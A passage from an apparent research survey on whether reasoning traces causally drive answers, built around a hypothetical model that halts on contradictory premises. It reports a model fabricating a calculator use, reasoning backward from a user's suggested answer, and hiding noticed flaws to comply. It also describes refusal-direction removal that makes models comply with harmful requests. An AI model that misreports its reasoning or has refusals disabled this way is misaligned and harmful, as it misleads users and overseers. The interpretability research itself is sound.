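A single set of dots removes nearly all the extra tokens along with the words, so this version of the test can't separate their effects. The score also counts any change in the answer as a sign of faithfulness, even if the dots merely confused the model.

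Accuracy is a poor substitute for these tests. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, writing a trace raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet the trace influenced the answer more than it did on any other task except algebra. A halting model could depend on its verdict even if it would score just as well without one.

Lanham and colleagues regard each test as ruling out one kind of unfaithfulness, and they acknowledge that their list of kinds may be incomplete. They could not check the results against the model's reasoning because they had no independent view of it.

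### Crossing the premises with the verdict

A complete experiment forces both verdicts on both contradictory and consistent premises, because falsifying the verdict might change the answer for one kind of premises and not the other. The preference templates supply suitable wording for the two verdicts, "Detect contradiction between premises" and "Premises are consistent".

The premises can come from the two versions of Anne's problem that contain the same words and differ only in which of two rules ends in "nice". The answer to the query should be True if the model deduces and False if it halts. "Anne is rough" is a better query than "Anne is cold". In the contradictory version, a model that has derived "nice" can easily use the added fact that Anne is not cold or not nice to argue that she isn't cold, so it could answer False without halting. To argue that she isn't rough, it would have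 to apply two rules backwards.

Let $p$ be 1 for contradictory premises and 0 for consistent ones, and let $v$ be 1 for the verdict "contradiction" and 0 for "consistent". The experimenter measures

$$F(p, v) = P(\text{False} \mid p, \text{do}(\text{verdict} = v))$$

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the verdict instead of letting the model write it. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, uses the same notation for forcing a step in a trace. If the model left to itself always writes the correct verdict, the effects of the premises are

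$$\text{total} = F(1,1) - F(0,0)$$

$$\text{direct} = F(1,0) - F(0,0)$$

$$\text{mediated} = F(1,1) - F(1,0)$$

The total effect is the sum of a direct effect, which comes from changing the premises while the verdict stays at "consistent", and a mediated effect, which comes from changing the verdict while the premises stay contradictory. The direct effect is direct only in that it bypasses the verdict. It includes the influence of everything the model computed while reading the premises, which later tokens can still use.

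Here are invented results for the three causal pictures and three kinds of mixture. The middle columns give the probability that the model answers False, and the total effect is 0.96 in every row.

| Invented model | Consistent premises, "consistent" | Consistent premises, "contradiction" | Contradictory premises, "consistent" | Contradictory premises, "contradiction" | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
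| Verdict causes the halt | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Premises cause both separately | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Answer settled first | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Both contribute | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Either is enough | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Both are needed | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

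In the first row, the premises influence the answer almost entirely through the verdict. When the premises are contradictory, changing the verdict to "consistent" lowers the probability of False from 0.98 to 0.04, a mediated effect of 0.94. When the verdict is fixed at "consistent", changing the premises from consistent to contradictory raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.04, a direct effect of 0.02.

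The next two rows are almost identical because the written verdict doesn't affect the model's answer in either case, so editing the verdict can't distinguish the two.

The last two rows show why the experiment also needs problems with consistent premises. A model that halts when *either* the premises or the verdict indicates a conflict has the same direct and mediated effects as one that ignores its verdict. But on consistent premises, a false report of a contradiction raises the first model's probability of answering False from 0.02 to 0.96. An experimenter who tested only contradictory problems would wrongly conclude that the verdict has no influence on it. This model is arguably the safest of the six, since it would still halt if one of the two safeguards failed.

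If the model sometimes writes the wrong verdict, the formulas need its own verdict rates. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the probabilities that it writes "contradiction" about contradictory and consistent premises. Then

$$\text{direct} = (1-q_0)\,[F(1,0) - F(0,0)] + q_0\,[F(1,1) - F(0,1)]$$

$$\text{mediated} = (q_1 - q_0)\,[F(1,1) - F(1,0)]$$

Suppose the model in the first row recognises only 70% of contradictions and never raises a false alarm. Its mediated effect is then 0.7 × 0.94, or about 0.66, although it follows every verdict as closely as before. A small mediated effect can therefore arise because the verdicts are unreliable or because the model ignores them. Reporting $q_1$ and $q_0$ separately would show which.

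### What happens after the forced sentence

The experimenter also has to decide whether to let the model keep writing after the forced verdict. Suppose the forced verdict is "Premises are consistent" in a problem about Anne. The model then deduces that she is both cold and nice, writes that this contradicts the second fact, and answers False. The forced verdict didn't change the answer, but the answer may still have depended on the sentence in the trace that corrected the verdict.

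Such corrections can be common. Khanzadeh negated the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o and let the agent continue. Another model judged that the final answer kept its meaning in 92% of general knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, compared with 20% of mathematical ones. The agent often identified the planted error in a later step and returned to its original conclusion. Khanzadeh counts these cases as unfaithful and calls the traces "reasoning theater". That conclusion is too strong if the agent wrote out its correction and then followed it. The results are also hard to assess because the paper describes 500 queries in one place and 30 audited traces in another.

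Running the experiment both ways would separate the two kinds of dependence. In one version, the experimenter forces the verdict and asks for the answer immediately, so the model has no chance to correct the verdict in writing. In the other, the model continues writing freely before it answers. If a false verdict changes the immediate answer but not the later one, the model responds to its verdict but can recover from a wrong one.

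The immediate version is harder because the model must deduce that Anne is rough without writing the steps, and a failed deduction also produces False. The rate of False answers for consistent premises with the verdict "consistent" shows how often this happens. If that rate is far above zero, the experimenter needs an easier query.

### Refusals of harmful requests

The closest measurements concern refusals of harmful or borderline requests, rather than halts on contradictions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied these refusals in four open reasoning models. Three, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, had learned to reason by distillation, which means training on a larger model's outputs. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had gone through reinforcement learning and explicit safety training.

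For each of 1,946 requests, the researchers generated five traces, then five responses from each trace. An automatic evaluator scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. They compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a request with the average standard deviation among responses that shared a trace. If one trace always led to refusal and another always to compliance, the standard deviation would be 0.5 for the request and 0 for each trace.

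Fixing the trace reduced the spread in all four models. A slight reduction would appear even if traces had no influence, because five scores tend to vary less than twenty-five. But in every model, the spread for some requests fell from about 0.5 to almost nothing, which is far too large a drop to be explained by the smaller number of scores. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average spread within a trace was only 0.003, though this model refused most requests anyway.

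This is good evidence that the trace affects the refusal. Two traces for the same request differ only because of random choices during sampling, so the request can't explain why one leads to refusal and the other to compliance. The comparison wouldn't work on the finished halting models, because they answer every contradictory test problem correctly, so their answers don't vary. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that a lack of variation doesn't mean a model decided before writing, since different traces may all lead it to the same decision. For halting models, an experimenter has to introduce variation by changing the verdict.

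To find out where in the trace the decision formed, the researchers selected 32 requests for which different traces led to opposite outcomes. They kept the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on, and had the model finish the trace ten times from each point. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome gradually became more certain. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it was often certain after one sentence.

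Very slight differences in how the trace opened could decide whether the model complied. In response to a request for instruction in identity theft, the average compliance score over 15 responses was 0.00 when the trace opened with a remark that someone was asking the model how to do this. The score was 0.98 when the trace opened with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it. A third opening, in which the model was trying to figure out how to educate someone about it, scored 0.18, so one phrase alone doesn't explain the effect. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on another model distilled from the same teacher.

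A halting model also learns its trace partly by imitation, and its verdict comes near the start, so forcing a verdict could plausibly have a large effect on the answer. However, in the identity theft example, the trace influences the response, but its opening sentences give no reason to refuse or comply, so a reader couldn't learn from them why the model refused. A trace can therefore have a large mediated effect and still explain very little, which is another reason to test rewordings of the verdict. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B may not be due to distillation, since the two models also differ in size.

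Yamaguchi and colleagues also intervened on the models' hidden states. They averaged the hidden states for requests that a model refused, subtracted the average for requests it complied with, and removed the resulting "refusal direction" from the hidden states while the model was writing. All four models became more willing to comply. The method worked less reliably than it had in earlier research on models that write no trace, and scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5–30%. In the paper's example, the model cited a policy in its original trace but looked for innocent explanations after the removal, and its response changed too, so the removal could have worked through the trace. Keeping the original trace fixed while removing the direction would show how much of the effect does not depend on changes to the trace.

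Refusing a harmful request differs from halting on a contradiction. A model can often recognise a harmful request from its subject, whereas Anne's contradiction appears only after several deductions. A refusal is also visible in the response, while a halting model's False could equally come from a failed deduction. A program can determine whether premises conflict, but no exact rule determines which borderline requests to refuse. A sentence about the premises is either true or false, so an experimenter can edit a true one precisely to make it false, which isn't possible with a sentence such as "someone is asking me how to do this".

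### Measuring confidence on logic problems

An answer can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* therefore measures confidence, using the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Its basic quantity is the margin between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \frac{\max_{\text{correct}} \ell - \max_{\text{wrong}} \ell}{S}$$

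Here $\ell$ is a token's score before conversion to a probability, and $S$ is the typical spread of scores across the model's vocabulary, which makes different models easier to compare. The researchers corrupt one step of the trace, delete everything after it and measure the margin again. Normalized logit difference decay (NLDD) is the percentage of the margin that is lost:

$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

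If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, the NLDD is −50, meaning the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

One of the three tasks was PrOntoQA, the set of true-or-false rule puzzles similar to Anne's. A typical corruption changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". The researchers used 100 problems per task and kept only cases where the model had originally answered correctly.

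| Model | Accuracy on PrOntoQA | NLDD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100% | 84.3 | 82.0 to 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 20.6 | 18.5 to 23.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99% | −52.5 | −58.0 to −46.5 |

The three models had nearly the same accuracy but responded very differently to corrupted reasoning. DeepSeek-Coder lost most of its confidence, and Gemma gained some. The models are close in size to the larger halting model and the puzzles are similar, so a perfect score on Bao and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether corrupted reasoning would lower or raise a halting model's confidence.

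Gemma's confidence clearly depended on its trace, though not in the expected direction. Its NLDD was −22.9 at step 11 of 16 and fell to −120.2 later in the trace, whereas a model that ignored its trace would have an NLDD near zero. The paper nevertheless interprets the result as post-hoc rationalization, with the trace distracting the model from an answer it had already computed. On arithmetic word problems, Gemma's NLDD was 61.5, so the negative effect isn't a fixed trait of the model.

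The corruption itself may have favoured one answer. If it inserts the word "No" and the correct answer is False, it could raise the model's confidence in False through association. Scoring puzzles with True and False answers separately would test this.

The same problem could arise with a halting model, because "contradiction" sounds negative and may make False more likely whatever the sentence means. A useful control is to force the verdict "There is no contradiction between the premises". If the model continues its deduction as it would after "Premises are consistent", it is responding to the meaning, but if it answers False, it is probably responding to the word.

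The researchers acknowledge that a low NLDD is ambiguous. Because they deleted everything after the corrupted step, a low score could mean that the model doesn't depend on that step or that the earlier steps were already sufficient. The step where corruption did the most damage, which they call the reasoning horizon, was usually 70–85% of the way through the trace, but on PrOntoQA it was the last step for both DeepSeek-Coder and Llama. Their search excluded the first step, where a halting model checks its premises, so it doesn't show how much early verdicts affect the answer.

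For halting models, the margin is the most useful part of this method because only a measure of confidence can detect an effect too small to change the answer. For example, a false verdict might reduce the probability of False only from 0.999 to 0.9.

### Traces that notice a flaw the answer ignores

A trace and its answer sometimes disagree without any intervention. Bao and colleagues report that GPT-4o often identified conflicts in their premises and then drew the forbidden conclusion anyway, but they give no count. They attribute this to "compartmentalization of verification and execution". So writing a correct verdict isn't always enough to make a model halt, at least if it hasn't been taught or told to.

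Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, counted such disagreements in models that process both images and text. Their 654 tasks pair an image with an instruction that has an unstated flaw, such as a reference to a missing object. The 272 contradiction tasks mostly show pages with conflicting details, such as a lipstick listing whose title and specifications name different brands. The researchers prompted each model to put its reasoning and final answer in separately marked sections, then had another model judge whether the model recognised the flaw in each section.

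| Model | Answer minus reasoning, all tasks | Answer minus reasoning, contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −23.2 | −37.5 |
| o3 | −14.5 | −34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.9 | −5.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | +1.1 | +0.4 |

The numbers are differences in percentage points, so GPT-4o recognised a contradiction far more often in its reasoning than in its answer. Over all tasks, it recognised 40.9% of flaws in its reasoning and only 17.7% in its answers. The small open models had almost no gap because they seldom recognised the flaw in their reasoning either. A gap near zero can also hide individual disagreements, if a model recognises the flaw only in its reasoning in some cases and only in its answer in others.

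Yan and colleagues think the larger models detect the flaws but don't mention them, in order to comply with the user. When the researchers required the models to begin with a clarifying question, 96.3% of GPT-4o's questions and 94.6% of o3's addressed the hidden flaw. But every task in that test had a flaw, so the result doesn't show how often a required question would challenge a sound instruction. It is also doubtful that GPT-4o detects the contradictions, because it was right only 28.7% of the time when the researchers asked it directly whether a page contained an inconsistency.

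The separate answer section may explain part of the gap. A model could mention the two brands in its reasoning, treat the matter as dealt with, and then give the brand the user asked for. Someone judging only the answer would conclude that the model had ignored the contradiction, although a user who read both parts would have seen the warning.

The written verdict and the answer should rarely disagree in halting models, because the training examples pair the verdict "contradiction" with a halt. Disagreements would be easy to count in the traces that Bao and colleagues' models have already produced. If a model wrote "contradiction" and then answered True, the verdict wasn't sufficient for a halt. If it wrote that contradictory premises were consistent and still answered False, the premises might have affected the answer directly, or the deduction might just have failed. Problems that produced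 either kind of disagreement would be worth testing with a forced verdict.

### Verdicts the model would write itself

One objection to forced verdicts is that the model would almost never write them itself. Preference training specifically made "Premises are consistent" less likely on contradictory problems, so the model's response to that verdict might reflect confusion rather than how it normally works. Lanham and colleagues suspected a similar effect when long rows of dots slightly reduced accuracy on two of their tasks.

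This objection is partly mistaken. A model computes the same hidden states whether it sampled the word "consistent" or an experimenter typed it, so it has no record of who chose the word. The only sign of interference is that the word is improbable in its context, and the experimenter can measure that probability and report it with the result.

The NLDD researchers tried to avoid unnatural text by rejecting corruptions that raised perplexity too much. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to the model, averaged over its tokens, so a single strange word can have little effect on it. In a 100-token text, replacing a near-certain word with one with a probability of one in a million multiplies the perplexity by only about 1.15. For a forced verdict, the probability of the verdict itself is more informative.

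Confusion should also affect the two-by-two results, mainly in the two mismatched conditions, where the written verdict is wrong. If a confused model tends to answer False, it will do so in both mismatched conditions and look as if either the premises or the verdict is enough to make it halt. If it tends to answer True, it will look as if both are needed. Those two patterns therefore need further checks. Confusion that pushes every answer in the same direction can't produce the results expected from a model that follows its verdict or one that ignores it, because such models give opposite answers in the two mismatched conditions.

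Resampling avoids forced text altogether. The experimenter has the model write many traces for the same contradictory problem, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and collects the occasional traces that call the premises consistent. Each trace is then cut just after the verdict, and the model completes it many times. The experimenter does the same with traces that report a contradiction and compares the two groups:

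$$P(\text{False} \mid \text{own verdict "contradiction"}) - P(\text{False} \mid \text{own verdict "consistent"})$$

All the text in this comparison comes from the model. The premises are identical, and so are the hidden states the model computed while reading them. Only random sampling determined which verdict the model wrote. If the answers differ, the difference must come from the written text. Any text before the verdict could also contribute, so the experimenter should compare traces with the same opening. Yamaguchi and colleagues apply the same idea to refusals, using sentence-by-sentence completions adapted from work by Paul Bogdan and colleagues.

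The main difficulty is finding enough false verdicts. A model that writes one in every 200 traces would produce about 50 in 10,000 attempts, which is manageable, but at one in a million the method is impractical. The experimenter could try new forms of contradiction or use less reliable models from earlier in training, such as Fusion-LRA and the models after the LIRE stage. False verdicts from these models could also be used as forced text for the finished model, so that the wording is at least what a closely related model wrote naturally. But testing whether the earlier models' answers depend on the verdict wouldn't settle the question for the finished model, because later training may have changed that dependence.

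Resampling also limits the test to problems where the model is uncertain, because it writes both verdicts only on those. The text may influence the model most on these problems. When the model detects the contradiction with near certainty, it might disregard a false verdict, but it hardly ever writes one, so these problems have to be tested by forcing the verdict. If the two methods gave very different results, that would suggest the verdict matters mainly when the model is unsure.

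## Testing the cause inside the network

The premises might cause the written verdict and the answer separately, or the model might compute its answer before the verdict. An experimenter has to change the hidden states to tell these cases apart, because editing the written verdict can't distinguish them. Bao and colleagues report no such experiment on their models, so the findings below come from other models and other tasks.

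### Copying a hidden state from one run to another

Activation patching replaces part of a model's computation on one input with the same part of its computation on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend two similar prompts that differ in one key fact, so that any effect comes from that difference. The two versions of Anne's problem with swapped rules fit this description. With "Anne is rough" as the query again, so that False indicates a halt, the experiment would go like this:

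1. Run the model on the contradictory version and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the consistent version, but at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the problem, overwrite the hidden state with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue. Record the probability that it writes "contradiction" as its verdict and the probability that it answers False.
4. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

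The result usually falls somewhere between the two original runs, so it helps to express it as a share of the gap:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{consistent}}}{P_{\text{contradictory}} - P_{\text{consistent}}}$$

If the probability of False is 0.02 on the consistent version, 0.98 on the contradictory one and 0.74 after the patch, the effect is (0.74 − 0.02)/(0.98 − 0.02), or 0.75. The verdict has a separate score, calculated the same way.

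The experimenter then repeats the patch with the verdict fixed at "Premises are consistent". If the copied state carries the information that the premises conflict, the three causal pictures predict:

| | Verdict the model writes | Answer after its own verdict | Answer after the fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict causes the halt | Contradiction | False | True |
| The premises cause both separately | Contradiction | False | False |
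| The model settles on the answer first | Contradiction | False | False |

In the first row, the copied state can change the answer only by changing the words, while in the other two it changes the answer even though the words stay the same. The information may still pass through the verdict's positions, because the hidden states there can carry more than the words do, but someone reading the trace would see "consistent" followed by a halt.

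Separating the last two rows takes a narrower edit. Suppose that $u$ is a direction of length 1 along which the hidden states differ when the model is about to answer True or False. The experimenter can change this leaning without changing the rest of the hidden state:

$$h' = h + (a - u \cdot h)\,u$$

Here $a$ is the usual value of $u \cdot h$ when the model is about to answer True. With $h = (3, 1)$, $u = (1, 0)$ and $a = -2$, the edited state is $(-2, 1)$. On the contradictory version, the edit should change the verdict to "consistent" only if the verdict depends on the answer the model is leaning toward. The experimenter has to repeat the edit at every token up to the verdict, because the model could otherwise recompute that leaning from the premises.

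In problems with a missing rule, the premises are consistent, but the correct answer to some queries is False. A model that gets both the verdict and the answer right on these problems can't be writing "contradiction" whenever it leans towards False, which already rules out the simplest answer-first explanation.

Copying a state from the contradictory run into the consistent one tests whether that state is sufficient to cause the halt, and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. If either the premises or the verdict is enough for a halt, the model will still halt when one signal of conflict is removed from a contradictory run, and will also halt when one is added to a consistent run. If the model needs both, removing one will prevent the halt, and adding one will not cause it.

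In ordinary patching, a copied state influences everything the model computes afterwards. Path patching restricts that influence to one chosen recipient, so an experimenter could change what the answer token receives from the premises without changing what the verdict tokens receive. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish mediation from amplification, which ordinary patching can't do. A written verdict might only amplify the halt, for example by raising the probability of False to 0.99 when the premises alone would have made it 0.90.

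### How one small model comes to write "this works"

The closest study of a trained verdict is *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, in which Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another and marks each failure "(not 28)". When it reaches 40 × 14 / 20, it writes "(this works)" and gives that as its answer.

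The researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and the required format. As in the last stage of Conflict-Aware Fusion, nothing rewarded the verdict itself. The trained model always wrote its attempts in the same way, so the researchers could examine its hidden states just before it wrote "this" or "not". After the first few layers, linear probes on these states usually distinguished solutions from failed attempts with more than 90% accuracy.

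They then looked for the parts of the network behind this difference. The feed-forward term in each layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, and the researchers selected the 50 in each layer that were closest to the probe's "solution found" direction. Some of these vectors raise the probability of words such as "yes" and "correctly". Switching off the selected vectors in the second half of the network lowered the probability of "this" from 0.98, but it remained the most likely word, so the model's verdict didn't change. The paper gives the lowered probability as 0.70, 0.54 and 0.51 in different places.

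Attention mattered more. Each layer has several attention heads, which independently bring in information from other positions. When the model had reached a correct solution, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. On 300 problems that the model had originally solved and marked as solved, switching off these heads almost always stopped it from recognising the solution. Switching off three of them, all in layer 17, had nearly the same effect. The "solution found" vectors in later layers also became much less active, which suggests that the heads compare the result with the target and the later vectors express the outcome in words.

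With these heads disabled, the model called correct solutions wrong and kept searching. The researchers disabled them only when the model was about to write a verdict, so the correct calculation was still in the trace for it to read. This is some evidence that the verdict controlled whether the model stopped. But later tokens could also use the hidden states computed while the heads were off. Leaving the heads on and forcing the model to write "not" would show whether the word alone keeps the search going.

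The researchers also produced false verdicts by adding the probe's direction to the hidden states. When the target was 46, the model reached 52, wrote "Yes, we got it!" and submitted that calculation as its answer. The verdict and the answer changed together, but this is consistent with all three causal pictures, because the added vector could have affected the answer directly as well as through the words. There are only a few such examples, and in one of them the model accepted a wrong result and then resumed its search.

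Reinforcement learning may have concentrated a mechanism that already existed. In the original Qwen2.5-3B, which solved CountDown when given five examples, switching off the 33 heads still disabled verification, but switching off the three had a weaker effect. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, switching off a much larger set of heads usually caused only a temporary mistake, in which the model rejected a correct solution, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it.

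CountDown is easier to check than Anne's premises because the target number is in the prompt and the model only has to compare two numbers. Lee and colleagues expect other tasks to use different components, and they don't claim to have found the complete mechanism even for CountDown. Other ways of selecting heads also disabled verification, mostly with sets of 8 to 17 heads. Still, the same procedure could reveal a shortcut in a halting model. If the verdict about Anne depended on heads that attend to "not cold or not nice" but hardly at all on heads that attend to the rules, the model would probably be reacting to the form of the added fact.

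### Removing a reasoning step from the weights

Editing a trace removes information from the text but not from the model's weights. If a model writes that Paris is in France and someone deletes the sentence, the model can still use the fact. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Contextual faithfulness concerns the influence of the text, while parametric faithfulness concerns whether the trace reflects what the model computes from its weights.

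Their method splits a trace the model has written into sentences. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model for five rounds to give that sentence a lower probability. The training changes only one of the feed-forward matrices in each layer, where earlier research suggests that models store facts. It targets only content words, so that the model doesn't forget how to write reasoning, and an extra loss term keeps the model's output on steps from other problems close to the original. They then ask each altered model for its answer without any reasoning. If training against any one sentence changes the answer, they count the trace as faithful.

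Three controls test whether the training removed the targeted step without changing much else. The step's probability fell by an average of 18.7% to 72.1%, depending on the model and dataset. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, the altered models kept 94.8% to 99.5% of their answers. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The table shows the percentage of traces that counted as faithful. The first number in each cell is for unlearning, and the second is for inserting a mistake into the text, one of the edits that Lanham and colleagues used.

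| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.6 / 16.2 | 44.3 / 18.0 | 29.3 / 29.9 | 30.7 / 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4 / 31.1 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0 / 31.6 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 30.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39.1 / 27.6 | 46.2 / 38.5 | 54.0 / 52.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |

Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 cases. Tutek and colleagues treat the unlearning figure as a lower bound because an answer can stay the same after unlearning for reasons other than unfaithfulness. The training may have failed to remove the knowledge, or the model may have had another way of reaching the answer.

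Some answers may also have changed by accident. Altering the models changed up to 5.2% of their answers to unrelated questions, and a typical trace has about five steps, each tested with its own altered model. If each alteration had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer, about 14% of traces would count as faithful by accident. Unlearning an irrelevant sentence and then asking the same question would measure these accidental changes more directly. The researchers have evidence of a deeper change in many cases. When they let the altered models reason again, GPT-4o-mini classified 67% to 94% of the new traces as supporting a different answer, but these traces came only from cases where the answer had already changed.

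Human ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning that step. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations.

The method suits questions that depend on stored facts better than it suits Anne's problem, where the prompt contains all the necessary facts. The preference training also uses the same verdict for every contradictory problem, so unlearning it would affect all of them. The experiment could still be useful. If the altered model could no longer write the verdict but still answered False on contradictory problems and correctly on consistent ones, the halt would have to depend on something else in the network.

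Training a model to score better on one kind of faithfulness can also improve its score on the other. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several traces per question, ranked them by one faithfulness measure and trained three models towards the highest-ranked traces. Training on text-based measures improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 comparisons, and training on parametric faithfulness improved the text-based measures in 47 of 55.

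These success rates are almost the same, at 83% and 85%, so they give little support to Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the parametric measure is the more reliable training target. Their stronger evidence is that the gains from text-based training varied widely between measures. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler-token test produced about 83% of the parametric improvement that direct training achieved, while training on the inserted-mistake test produced about 21%. Direct training improved the parametric score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two kinds of faithfulness therefore seem related, but a good score on one text-based test is a poor guide to the result of intervening on the weights.

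### Written arithmetic compared with internal steps

Before patching, researchers have to guess which states to change. Attribution graphs help them find candidates by mapping how parts of the network influence one another on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built these graphs with a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component approximates the feed-forward layers. The graphs connect features, patterns of internal activity that researchers can often match to a concept.

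Researchers at Anthropic used such graphs to study how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku handled three calculations. In the first, it needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written reasoning described. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

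The third prompt asked for the same cosine but included an answer the user had supposedly worked out by hand. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the suggested answer was 4. Internally, the model divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the value of the cosine. Its written reasoning used the cosine to calculate the answer, although the model had derived that cosine from the answer. This matches the causal picture in which a model writes its reasons to fit an answer.

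The researchers tested this explanation by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for division by 5, and each suppression moved the model away from 0.8. When they varied the suggested answer, the model's reasoning always ended at the suggestion with the cosine but always reached the correct result with the square root. These explanations of particular prompts are well supported, but the researchers had a clear idea of what they were looking for. The graphs can also miss computations, and they didn't show why the model attended to the suggestion.

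In another experiment, the model's own words helped it detect a harmful request. The request for bomb-making instructions was disguised, so the word "bomb" first appeared in the model's reply. The features for making a bomb became active only later, when the model wrote "To make a bomb". When the researchers activated one of those features at the first mention of "bomb", the model could refuse immediately. A hidden state was therefore sufficient to cause the refusal, but in the normal run the model needed its written text to reach that state. A halting model's verdict might similarly combine information that the hidden states had not yet combined.

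For Anne's problem, a graph leading to the word "contradiction" should include features for the intermediate conclusions, such as that Anne is rough and that she is young. A graph that led straight from the words "not" and "or" to the verdict would suggest a shortcut, which the experimenter could test by suppressing those features.

### Concepts shared by the trace and the answer

Even when a trace and a direct answer involve the same internal concepts, those concepts may not drive the answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether the concepts were shared and whether they drove the answer. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of many features, most of them inactive at any one time.

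They ran each model twice on the same question, once to answer directly and once to answer after its own trace. At the position of the answer, they identified the features that were active in both runs. They then subtracted the shared features from the hidden state in the direct run and measured how much the probability of the answer fell:

$$\Delta p = P(\text{answer} \mid r) - P(\text{answer} \mid r')$$

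Here $r$ is the original hidden state and $r'$ is the state without the shared features. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, $\Delta p$ is 0.6.

Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared features had a large effect. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost none, and a control matched for the size of the change also had little effect. Similarity between the two runs barely predicted the effect of removing the shared features. Among questions with above-median similarity, 54% had an above-median $\Delta p$, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some features with a large effect corresponded to nothing in the written trace, and some of the trace's content didn't appear among the most active features.

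The test changes the direct run and leaves the trace alone, so it can't show that the trace affects the answer. A halting model could score high even if the premises cause the verdict and the answer separately, because the same detected conflict might produce False in both runs. Wang and colleagues also used only questions where the two runs gave the same answer, so the shared features might represent the answer itself. They report a separate check that they believe rules this out. The test would be fairly easy to adapt, since one of their models was Qwen3-8B, for which sparse autoencoders already exist. An experimenter would first have to confirm that these autoencoders still work on the model after halting training.

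Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), copied a few features from runs with written reasoning into runs without it. On school mathematics problems, this made the correct answer more likely in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* describes a version of this experiment that copies whole hidden states, one token at a time. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B's traces and 28% of those from Qwen2.5-7B's made the direct run answer correctly. A state could do this even if its trace had ended in a wrong answer. The same experiment would be informative on traces in which Fusion-LRA wrongly passed contradictory premises. If states from those traces made a direct run halt, the model had detected a conflict despite passing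 the premises. The experimenter would also need to copy states from consistent problems as a control, because with only two possible answers, a disruptive patch will often produce False by accident.

How long an edit to the text affects the hidden states also matters. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into the traces of Qwen3-4B as it judged whether requests were safe, and tracked its hidden states along a direction that separates safe from unsafe requests. When the model depended on its reasoning, the flawed step shifted the hidden states for several steps. Otherwise, the shift was small and brief. The researchers had sorted the cases by whether such errors harmed the model's performance, so some difference was likely. In a halting model, the same measurement could show whether the internal sign of a conflict fades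 after someone forces the verdict "consistent" or persists while the model keeps deducing despite it.

### Unnatural states and backup pathways

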